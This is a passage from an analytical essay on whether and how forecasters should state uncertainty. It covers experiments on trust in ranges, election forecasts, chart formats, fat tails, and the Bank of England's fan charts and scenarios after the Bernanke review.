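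On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21. A forecaster who replaces numbers with a vague warning to seem less technical may therefore lose more trust than one who states a range.

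Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers now know it is less exact than it looked. Forecasters have more reason to worry about whether readers still trust them, and the experiments are reassuring on that point. The third experiment also suggests keeping the central estimate, because a range beside it did not significantly lower trust in the number, but a range on its own did. This may partly explain what went wrong for Makridakis's executives, who received only a range.

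In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some participants and doubled it for others, but this did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Participants had nothing to compare the width with, so they may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow. Adding the word "estimated" or "around" did not make the figures seem more uncertain either.

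The researchers then ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others also saw a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers noticed the extra uncertainty in the range, but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change significantly.

People may judge uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about a past fact, such as last quarter's unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. Much as in the earlier results, trust in the number fell slightly when it came with a range and more when it came with a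 vague warning. In a second study, 2,309 people in the United Kingdom read either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw its range, 371 to 1,081.

Adding the range did not significantly change trust in either number or its source. But it also did not make the numbers seem more uncertain, so some participants may have paid little attention to it. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust, although it had in the road-salting experiment. One likely reason is that the road-salting students used the forecasts night after night and saw what followed, while someone who reads a range once cannot learn that it is reliable.

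*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research and concludes that the effects of communicating uncertainty vary between people and formats, and that the evidence is limited. The review concerns facts that someone could in principle look up, so it offers only indirect support for stating the uncertainty of a forecast.

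### Election forecasts and turnout

Before the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at between 70% and 99%, according to Good Authority. Many people were shocked when she lost, although a 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance of defeat. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which such forecasts made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and reduced turnout.

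An election forecast can give a candidate's expected share of the vote or the chance of winning. If a forecaster expects a candidate in a two-way race to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. Both figures come from the same forecast distribution, but 52% sounds like a close race and 84% like a landslide. Pew Research Center reports that forecasts of the chance of winning gave an impression of a more decisive victory than forecasts of vote share did, and that very high or very low chances reduced voting in an economic game that stood in for an election.

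The game is the weakest part of the evidence. Real voters may turn out from habit or duty, or because of another contest on the same ballot, and they also hear about polls and pundits. The researchers replied to criticism from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in R-bloggers' *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, conceding that they could not definitively say from their work whether forecasts had played a decisive role in 2016. The post also quotes Clinton recalling people who apologised for not voting because they had thought she did not need them, but such stories cannot show how many voters stayed at home.

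A later experiment came closer to real conditions. During the 2022 midterm elections, researchers used four different charts to show 1,327 people in 15 states forecasts of the races for governor. The charts heightened emotions and increased trust in the forecasts, but had only a slight effect on whether people intended to take part. People don't always act on their intentions, so the size of any effect on turnout remains uncertain.

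Even if election forecasts do affect turnout, that would not justify reporting a single number. Westwood and colleagues compared forecasts given as a chance of winning with forecasts given as an expected vote share, which can also be reported with a margin of error. Their results show that a correct probability can mislead people who mistake it for a margin of victory. Forecasters could reduce this risk by reporting the expected vote share and its range alongside the chance of winning. Some risk would remain, because an election forecast can change the behaviour it predicts, just as a traffic forecast can persuade drivers to stay away.

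### How the format changes what people see

*Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of showing the same forecast. In the study, 138 participants chose a ship to carry vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000, but ice more than a metre thick would stop it, and the spoiled cargo would cost another £8,000. A large ship cost £5,000 and could get through. Participants saw a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of thick ice, given in words or in one of three charts. A spaghetti plot drew each of ten model runs as a line, while a fan chart and a box plot summarised the same runs.

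The format made no consistent difference to which ship people chose. Out of three decisions, experts made an average of 1.81 that the researchers counted as rational and non-experts made 1.67, while tossing a coin would average 1.5. But the scoring is flawed because the researchers put the break-even probability at 56%, when the costs they describe put it at 50%. The small ship's expected cost is £1,000 plus £8,000 times the chance of thick ice, which equals the large ship's £5,000 when that chance is 50%. One of the three forecasts gave a 50% chance, so neither choice was better, and the experiment had less power to detect differences than it appears to have.

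The experiment also does not test the fifth premise directly. The published analysis left out the single-line forecast, so it compares different ways of stating uncertainty but does not compare them with leaving uncertainty out. Participants had no money at stake and no time limit. Time may matter, because Mulder and colleagues cite a study of wildfire maps in which the format affected decisions mainly when people had to hurry.

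The formats did change how much uncertainty people saw. When the chance of thick ice was 30%, the gap between the thinnest and thickest ice that participants thought possible averaged 1.60 metres with the spaghetti plot, 1.48 with the box plot and 1.38 with the fan chart. The spaghetti plot could be expected to give a wider gap, because it showed the most extreme runs while the other two stopped at the 10th and 90th percentiles. But people also saw less uncertainty in the fan chart than in the box plot, even though both showed the same percentiles.

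The table applies four formats to the earlier sales forecast, which has a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 20.

| Format | What the user sees | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of crossing a threshold | A 10% chance of selling more than 526 units | The percentage is a share of something else |
| Prediction interval | A 95% chance of selling 461 to 539 units | The ends are the lowest and highest possible sales |
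| Fan chart | Shaded bands that widen over the coming months | Nothing can happen outside the shading |
| Dot plot | Twenty equally likely values, two of them above 526 | The highest dot is the highest possible outcome |

A threshold probability suits someone with one decision to make, such as whether to salt a road. The usual mistake is to misread what the percentage refers to. Some people think a 30% chance of rain means that it will rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. The wording also has to fit the decision. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when shown the probability of winds above 20 knots, and far more when shown the probability of winds below 20 knots, though each number implies the other.

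An interval helps users with different thresholds only if they notice its stated probability. Some decision-makers at Grand Forks took the outlook's two figures as the limits of how high the river could rise. In experiments with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, people's trust in an interval barely depended on whether it was labelled 50% or 25%. Forecasters can help by saying how often the outcome should fall outside the interval, such as one month in twenty.

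Fan charts like the Bank of England's show uncertainty increasing with time, but readers can easily mistake the outer edge for a limit on what can happen. In the ice experiment, a fifth of outcomes should have fallen outside the shading, but Mulder and colleagues suspect that some participants missed this in the key and reported the range they saw.

A dot plot lets readers judge probability by counting. With twenty dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so a manager who will accept a 10% risk of running out can stock enough to leave only two dots above the stock level. But twenty dots can't show rare outcomes. The highest dot is at 539 units, and a reader could easily forget that sales have a one-in-forty chance of going higher. A stated probability would be safer for a town worried about a 1% chance of a flood.

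### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best evidence for the fifth premise comes from American students who made the same choice many times and learned the outcome immediately each time. But a city official may face only one serious flood in a career. LeClerc notes that immediate, repeated feedback could also help people without much schooling, and describes an experiment by Anthony Patt with farmers in Zimbabwe. The farmers chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel whose sections represented the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved over several rounds, although they had little or no formal training in mathematics. However, the wheel showed them the probabilities plainly, unlike a real seasonal forecast.

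Field studies more often show that people will look at probabilities than that probabilities improve their decisions. A University of Washington website offering percentiles and probabilities for local weather drew about two million unique visits after it opened in 2005. It showed 80% intervals for temperature, and almost nobody asked for wider ones. But visitors chose to use the site, and nobody compared their decisions with those of people using ordinary forecasts.

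Instructions without probabilities often fail in disasters too. About 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". Some may have lacked a car or somewhere to go, which no forecast format can fix. Nobody knows whether a stated probability would have persuaded more of them to leave, and there is reason to doubt it, since the students in the road-salting study were reluctant to act on low probabilities.

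### Giving some users a single number

The statistician Adrian Raftery, who wrote *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* in 2014, recommends fitting the amount of detail to the user. He distinguishes five kinds:

- Low-stakes users, such as someone choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt, often need only the best single forecast.
- General assessors want to know roughly how reliable a forecast is.
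- Change assessors want to know whether a new figure, such as a rise in HIV infections, is outside the range they should have expected.
- Risk avoiders want to keep the chance of a bad outcome below some level.
- Decision theorists can state their costs and calculate the best action.

Raftery thinks decision theorists are rarer than statisticians tend to assume, because many people do not know their losses or cannot put them on one scale. The International Whaling Commission faced this problem when it set quotas for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales. Its scientists could not expect members to agree on how to weigh the loss of a whale against the benefit to an Inuit community, but the members could agree on an acceptable risk. Raftery and his colleagues calculated a forecast distribution for the number of whales hunters could take in a year without shrinking the population. The scientists recommended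 the distribution's 5th percentile as an upper limit, and the commission set the quota slightly below it.

After that, most of the discussion concerned this one number, and policy makers largely ignored the rest of the distribution. Over the next ten years, the whale population grew substantially and the hunt continued. There was no comparison group, so the population might also have grown under another rule. But the case does show that a body with conflicting interests can use a distribution without every member having to study it.

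Raftery's department used more of the distribution when it decided how many graduate students to offer funding. Before 2010 it had worked from expected numbers of acceptances and grants, and it often ended up with too few students, losing about four teaching posts a year to other departments. Raftery then calculated the distribution of lost posts for different numbers of offers. With 20 offers, the department was about as likely to lose posts as to have too many students to fund. The head of the department chose 23, which left about a one-in-three chance of losing posts, and the department funded everyone who accepted. This is weak evidence, because it covers one year and the users were statisticians, but they were able to use the distribution without putting a number on how bad it would be to lose a post.

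Although the whaling limit gives its user only one number, it meets in substance the duty to report uncertainty in full. The scientists had to calculate the whole distribution to find its 5th percentile, and the commission knew what risk it was accepting. If the scientists had chosen the 5% themselves and announced the limit as a plain prediction, they would have hidden both the uncertainty and a political choice about how much risk to take with the whales.

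A temperature forecast for someone choosing a shirt can leave out the uncertainty without doing harm, as long as the spread would not change the choice. But the same forecast may also reach a fruit grower worried about frost. The forecaster can put the single number first and make the probabilities easy to find, although some readers who need them will never look. The 49-foot outlook at Grand Forks was also a single number, and it went to people who needed to know how much higher the river might rise.

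## Uncertainty that probabilities may not capture

A prediction interval can mislead in the same way as a single number. A forecaster might calculate from past sales that next month's sales have a 95% chance of falling between 461 and 539 units. That calculation assumes that next month will resemble the past. A firm that reads the forecast may think it knows how uncertain next month is, but if nobody can say how likely the assumption is to fail, the interval gives a kind of false certainty, and no forecaster can report uncertainty in full.

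### Knight's distinction and the Bayesian reply

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure a probability, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but nearly the same share bursts every year, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory has no large group of similar decisions from which to calculate a probability. John Maynard Keynes made the same point in 1937 when he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

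Bayesians reply that a probability is a degree of belief, so anyone with an opinion can state one. They could offer the manufacturer a choice between two bets. One pays £1,000 if the factory makes a profit, and the other pays £1,000 if a ball drawn at random from balls numbered 1 to 100 has a number no higher than k. If k is 5, she will probably bet on the factory, and if k is 95, she will bet on the ball. The value of k at which she switches is her probability, in percent, that the factory will make a profit.

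Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the view of probabilities as degrees of belief in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that these beliefs should obey the rules of probability because someone whose beliefs break the rules can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks a factory has a 70% chance of making a profit and a 50% chance of not making one. She should then be willing to pay £70 for a ticket worth £100 if the factory makes a profit, and £50 for a ticket worth £100 if it does not. The two tickets cost her £120 and pay £100 whatever happens, so she loses £20.

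Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people's choices do not fit any set of probabilities. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. Strict Bayesians call this a mistake, while others think it is reasonable to treat a known chance of one third differently from a guess.

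The Bayesian reply shows that a forecaster can always state a number, but the second premise also requires a way to check it. Measuring a forecaster's calibration over hundreds of unrelated events is a partial check, because it tests their judgement only on questions of that kind. A forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's elections may still know nothing useful about the price of copper in twenty years. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, which depends on how many comparable cases there are and how closely they resemble the new one.

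### What fat tails do

Even with a long record, a forecaster may be unable to measure the chance of an extreme outcome. Under a normal curve, the chance of a forecast error larger than five standard deviations is about 1 in 1.7 million. Under a Student's t distribution with the same standard deviation and three degrees of freedom, which give it fatter tails, the chance is 1 in 309. A firm that makes one forecast a day would expect such an error about once in 4,800 years under the normal curve and once in ten months under the t distribution.

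For the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the probability of missing by more than k standard deviations is

1 − (2/π) × (arctan k + k/(1 + k²))

For k = 5, this gives 0.0032. When k is large, a miss twice as large is only about eight times as rare. The table also includes a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and all three curves have the same standard deviation.

| | Normal curve | t, five degrees of freedom | t, three degrees of freedom |
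|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the normal curve's 95% interval | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Miss of more than 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 72 |
| Miss of more than 5 standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 750 | 1 in 309 |
| Miss of more than 10 standard deviations | 1 in 7 × 10²² | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

The three curves assign nearly the same probability to the 95% interval, so a good record of coverage at that level cannot show which of them is right. In twenty years of monthly forecasts, about twelve outcomes should fall outside the interval under the normal curve and about ten under the fattest-tailed one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even if the fattest-tailed curve is correct, there is a 46% chance that the record will not contain a miss of five standard deviations.

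The fatness of a tail is hard to estimate from data that contain few extremes, which helps to explain Makridakis's condition that forecasters can measure uncertainty only where it is not fat-tailed. Read literally, the condition is too strict, because a forecaster who knew that errors followed a particular t distribution could state the chance of any miss. Estimation is harder still when that distribution has two degrees of freedom or fewer, because the variance is infinite and the standard deviation of past errors does not converge as more errors are recorded.

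A forecaster may have good evidence for an 80% or 95% interval and almost none for the chance of a disaster. The interval is enough for a shop, but a town deciding how high to build a levee needs the tail of the distribution, where the record provides the least evidence. The town's forecaster should state that this evidence is weak and show how much the answer changes under different plausible assumptions about the tail.

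### Recht's case against error bars

In *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026), Ben Recht, the computer scientist whose example of chaos appeared earlier, raises the broader objection that most uncertainty cannot be quantified. He was responding to Manski's proposal that the Congressional Budget Office publish the 10% and 90% quantiles of its estimates.

Recht begins with officials' desire for a clear and objective report of uncertainty. This leads them to numbers, which in practice are almost always prediction intervals. Forecasters usually assume a normal curve, estimate its variance and extend the interval two standard deviations in each direction. Recht also mentions simulation and the use of past errors, and thinks there are few other methods. This is a fair description of common practice, but having few methods does not show that those methods fail.

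His next, more serious premise is that the stated probability depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and that the forecaster cannot put a further number on the doubt about the model. He says a good engineer just doubles the error bars.

When people make forecasts repeatedly, they can check their intervals by counting how many outcomes fell inside, without verifying each modelling decision. The count also shows how much to widen the intervals. In the worst result from the early forecasting competitions, 95% intervals contained 76.8% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, the right correction was to multiply the widths by about 1.6, and doubling them would have raised coverage to 98%. The financial executives' 80% intervals contained 36.3% of share returns, and on the same assumption, doubling those would have raised coverage only to about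 65%. The engineer's rule is already a rough quantification, and forecasters can use past errors to improve on it.

That answer does not work for the forecasts Manski had in mind, because nobody can check a bill's budget score against an outcome. Here Recht is right that the probability depends heavily on judgement.

Recht also suspects that forecasters like probabilities because a probabilistic forecast can't be wrong. Proper scoring rules answer most of this complaint, but only when there are many outcomes to score. A forecaster who makes one long-range forecast can use an interval to avoid being proved wrong for a whole career.

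He then asks what anyone would do with an interval. A chance of rain helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, but he finds error bars on economic growth much harder to connect to a decision. Certainty equivalence shows that they are sometimes useless. But a finance ministry that must keep its deficit below a legal limit can use the probability of exceeding that limit to decide how much room to leave. Whether an interval matters depends on the decision, so the premise holds for only some growth forecasts.

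Recht's last point is the most persuasive. People want to know what to do if the forecaster's account of the world is wrong and how they would recover, and an interval does not help them with that. Manski lists many sources of uncertainty in policy analysis, and Recht thinks only a couple of them can be quantified. But one measurable source could cause most of the error. Past forecast errors also include the effects of every source that was active at the time, listed or not, though not the effects of anything new. Recht's conclusion therefore supports describing what the model omits as well as giving an interval, but it gives much less reason to withhold an interval that has a good record.

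### The Bank of England's fan charts

Manski had offered the Bank of England's fan chart as a model for the Congressional Budget Office. In April 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank abolish the chart. The Bank had asked him to review its forecasting after a run of large errors. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), drew on about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank, where he sat in on meetings of the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates.

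The Bank began publishing fan charts in the 1990s. By the time of the review, it made them in four steps.

1. The committee and its staff agreed on a central projection, the path they thought most likely for inflation, growth or unemployment.
2. The staff set the width of the fan from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020.
3. The committee widened or narrowed the fan if it thought the future was more or less uncertain than usual.
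4. The committee skewed the fan if it thought a miss was more likely in one direction.

*The Inflation Report projections* explained in 1998 that the Bank of England used a "two-piece" normal distribution because a normal curve cannot be skewed. The distribution joins halves of two normal curves at the most likely value. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, and the standard deviation is 1 point for the lower half and 2 points for the upper half. Inflation then has a two-thirds chance of exceeding 2%, and its mean is 2.8%. So the committee's view of the risks changed the mean forecast as well as the chart.

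#### Why Bernanke wanted to remove them

Bernanke called using past errors a defensible first step, although it does not account for changes in the economy or in the forecasting process. His main complaint was that the adjustments in steps 3 and 4 had "little or no explicit grounding in data or quantitative analysis" and so gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted each chart without working out what the change implied for the others, although a greater risk of high inflation should also affect the outlook for unemployment. Consistent charts would have required hundreds of simulations with different economic shocks, which he considered impractical.

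Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts were of little use for communication, and the media rarely showed them. He recommended replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty, containing the record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones, a description of the risks in words, and references to alternative scenarios. He also recommended dropping the mean forecasts, since they depended on the skew.

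Bernanke wanted to keep a chart of past errors, which is a numerical measure of uncertainty. He objected to numbers that came from a committee's impression but looked as if they came from data.

The errors that prompted the review show how far the past can mislead. British gas prices rose by 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022, and central banks generally failed to predict the inflation that followed. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, but this does not help someone who relied on the width of an earlier fan chart.

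#### The responses

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but said it would have to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace them.

In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, economists who follow the Bank disagreed about fan charts and scenarios. Tomasz Wieladek thought scenarios could be a very effective addition to the Bank's forecasts. Kate Barker accepted that the charts had probably outlived their time, but doubted that scenarios could convey uncertainty about how a known shock feeds through the economy. Michael Grady called removing the charts a retrograde step. Charles Goodhart pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing among them is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart".

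David Aikman added an objection that bears on the second premise. Over a long period, anyone can check whether inflation fell inside the bands of a fan chart as often as it should have, and the Bank used to do this routinely. But he saw no clear way to hold a committee to account for its scenarios. An economist who did not contribute to the collection suggested to the editors that the Bank would have made the same decisions however it had presented its forecasts, because it had misjudged the economy.

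Aikman and Goodhart argue more convincingly than Bernanke about using scenarios as a replacement, but less convincingly about the skew. A committee could have tested its adjustments by comparing the scores of its adjusted fan charts with those of charts based only on past errors, and kept the adjustments only if they improved the score.

#### What the Bank publishes now

In May 2025, Lombardelli (2025), the Bank of England's deputy governor for monetary policy, explained in *Central bank communications and uncertainty* why the Bank was using scenarios more. She said a fan chart shows that inflation may differ from the baseline but does not help people understand how and why. She expected the main lessons from scenarios to be about direction more than exact figures. That October, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*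 that the Bank would keep the fan charts "for now" but base them only on past errors. The committee would express its view of the balance of risks in words.

The Iran war soon tested the new approach. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios instead of a single forecast, Reuters (2026) reported. In June, committee member Taylor (2026) argued in *Central reservations* that a central forecast would remain at the core of the committee's work. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November again contains a central projection, along with fan charts and two scenarios. In one scenario, energy prices rise further and push up other prices and wages. In the other, households and firms cut their spending. The central projection and both scenarios assume the path of interest rates that financial markets expected.

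| Inflation in the last quarter of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation scenario | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

In July the Bank had expected inflation of 2.1% at the end of 2027, so its central projection nearly doubled in one season as energy prices rose. The fan should contain 90 out of 100 outcomes, but the Bank says it does not represent the skew of current risks. The Bank has therefore dropped the skew, which Bernanke criticised more than any other part of the chart, and kept the 90% range, which outsiders can check.

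The Bank leaves its pandemic errors out of the calculation for its fan chart because the period was exceptional. This may give a better picture of an ordinary year, but exceptional periods produce the large errors that make a distribution's tails fat. A reader who treats the 10% outside the fan as the full chance of a surprise is therefore assuming that nothing comparable to the pandemic will happen again.

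Other central banks increasingly use scenarios to complement tools such as fan charts, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (Bell, Chavaz and colleagues, 2026).

### Scenarios, ranges of probabilities and ratings of the evidence

The Bank's combination is one of several ways to report uncertainty that a forecaster cannot measure well. Each gives a decision-maker different information.

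| What the forecaster supplies | What it allows a decision-maker to do | What the decision-maker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution based on past errors | Weigh costs against probabilities and check the coverage later | Warning of events unlike those in the record |
| Scenarios without probabilities | See how a plan might fail and why | A guide to how much to spend on preventing each failure |
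| Scenarios with probabilities | Compare the expected costs of plans | In many cases, good evidence for the probabilities |
| Range of probabilities | Act if every probability in the range favours the same choice | An answer if the range includes the threshold for acting |
| Distribution with a rating of the evidence | Treat poorly supported forecasts with more caution | A measure of how much more caution is right |

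The Bank's summary of its two scenarios gives no probabilities. Readers may treat the lowest and highest figures for the end of 2027, 3.6% and 5.5%, as the limits of what could happen, as some officials at Grand Forks did with the flood outlook. They may also overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is. The adverse scenario requires both higher energy prices and a strong reaction from wages and prices, so it cannot be more probable than higher energy prices alone.

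Adding probabilities solves part of this, but first the forecaster has to say what each probability refers to. Inflation will almost certainly not follow any of the three paths exactly, so each scenario has to stand for a group of futures, such as all those in which gas costs at least a quarter more than markets expect. The groups must cover every possibility without overlapping. If the Bank gave the central group a 60% chance, the weaker demand group 25% and the adverse group 15%, and each group's average inflation matched its scenario, expected inflation at the end of 2027 would be 4.1%. People could score such probabilities over the years, but the committee would have to choose them by judgement, as it did the skew.

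#### Ranges of probabilities

A forecaster who cannot defend a single probability can give a lower and an upper one, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. The evidence at Grand Forks supported a chance of between 9% and 29% that the river would rise above 52 feet. By the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying at every probability in that range, and one that costs 40% is not worth buying at any of them. A measure that costs 20% is worth buying at only some of them, so the city needs a further rule, such as using the highest probability in the range or the midpoint. It might reasonably use the highest when lives are in danger.

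A range of probabilities suits Ellsberg's urn, where the chance of drawing a black ball could be anything from zero to two thirds. A range also shows users when better evidence would be worth gathering, because they need it only if the range includes the probability at which they would change their decision. But the ends of the range are also precise numbers that someone has to justify. Ranges also make vague forecasts harder to penalize. The observed frequency can never fall outside a range of 0% to 100%, and it will rarely fall outside one of 10% to 60%.

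#### Combining a rating with a dot plot

Forecasters can also keep the distribution and separately rate the evidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this with its statements of confidence. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use both pieces of information at once, in a task adapted from the road-salting experiment.

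In an experiment, ninety people recruited online managed a Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from the cold. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and withholding them cost $6,000 if the temperature fell below 32°F. Participants saw each forecast as a dot plot of twenty equally likely temperatures, with a standard deviation of 2°F. The best strategy was to send blankets whenever the mean forecast was below 33.94°F, the point at which the chance of freezing reaches one in six. Participants first saw twelve forecasts without a confidence rating, then 36 that each came with a statement that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in it.

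People took more risk than the best strategy allowed when forecasts had no confidence rating. They became more cautious once ratings were added, and the lower the stated confidence, the more cautious they were. When confidence was low, they sent blankets more readily than the dot plot alone could justify. Everyone saw the unrated forecasts first, so practice or the new instructions may partly explain why people became more cautious once ratings appeared. The high, medium and low confidence forecasts came in random order, so practice and instructions cannot easily explain the differences between them.

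A second experiment with another ninety people also varied the spread of the dots, using standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3°F. People responded to both kinds of uncertainty, but more to the spread than to the stated confidence. Their trust, however, fell as the stated confidence fell and barely changed with the spread.

Padilla and colleagues recommend that forecasters give ratings alongside distributions whenever possible. The results only partly support this, because people reacted to the ratings so differently. In the second experiment, between 32% and 41% of participants, depending on the spread, were less cautious with a low-confidence forecast than with an unrated one. Nobody can say how cautious participants should have been, because "low confidence" had no defined meaning in degrees or dollars.

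A forecaster who knows how much larger errors tend to be when confidence is low should include that in the distribution. If errors are typically 50% larger for remote valleys, the standard deviation there should be 3°F instead of 2°F, and the forecast temperature for sending blankets rises to 34.90°F. A separate confidence rating is useful for doubt that remains after this correction, such as doubt about a valley that nobody has made a forecast for before.

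### Choosing a plan that holds up across scenarios

A decision-maker without trustworthy probabilities can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every scenario. The Bank's November report takes a step towards this by testing two ways of setting interest rates. One is a simple rule that responds to spare capacity in the economy and to inflation excluding energy prices. The other calculates the interest rate path that best balances inflation, output and changes in interest rates. In the adverse scenario, the calculated path is 0.7 percentage points higher on average than in the central projection, and the simple rule's path is 0.3 points higher. The simple rule does not return inflation to the 2% target within the forecast period in either case.

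The calculated path differs for each scenario, so it shows what the committee should do if it knew which scenario it was in. The simple rule is closer to a test of robustness, because the committee could follow it without knowing the scenario.

The test works the same way for a firm that has to buy gas for next year. Suppose the gas would cost £100,000 at the prices traders expect, £70,000 if prices fall and £150,000 if they rise sharply. A supplier offers a fixed price of £110,000. The firm can pay the market price, fix the price of all its gas or fix the price of half. For each scenario, it works out what each plan would cost and the plan's regret, which is how much more it would cost than the cheapest plan.

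| Plan | Cost if prices fall | Cost at expected prices | Cost if prices rise sharply | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the market price | £70,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 | £40,000 |
| Fix half | £90,000 | £105,000 | £130,000 | £20,000 |
| Fix everything | £110,000 | £110,000 | £110,000 | £40,000 |

Fixing half has the smallest maximum regret, but a firm that cares only about the highest bill it could face would fix everything. These two rules lead to different choices without using any probabilities, so the firm has to decide which kind of bad result it most wants to avoid.

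Rough probabilities can still help. Suppose the firm gives falling prices a 25% chance. Fixing everything then has a lower expected cost than paying the market price only if the chance of a sharp rise is above 35%. The firm may not know whether that chance is 10% or 20% and still be confident that it is below 35%. Fixing half never has a lower expected cost than both alternatives, because its cost is always midway between theirs. It appeals to a firm that distrusts the probabilities or could not easily absorb a large bill.

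The result also depends on which scenarios the firm includes. In a repeat of the 520% rise of 2021–22, gas at the market price would cost £620,000. If the firm includes that scenario, the largest regret from fixing half rises to £255,000, while the largest regret from fixing everything remains £40,000, provided the supplier stays in business. Adding this one scenario reverses the choice, however unlikely it is. Leaving it out has the same effect on the plan as giving it a probability of zero. A firm that avoids stating probabilities therefore still has to judge which events are likely enough to include.
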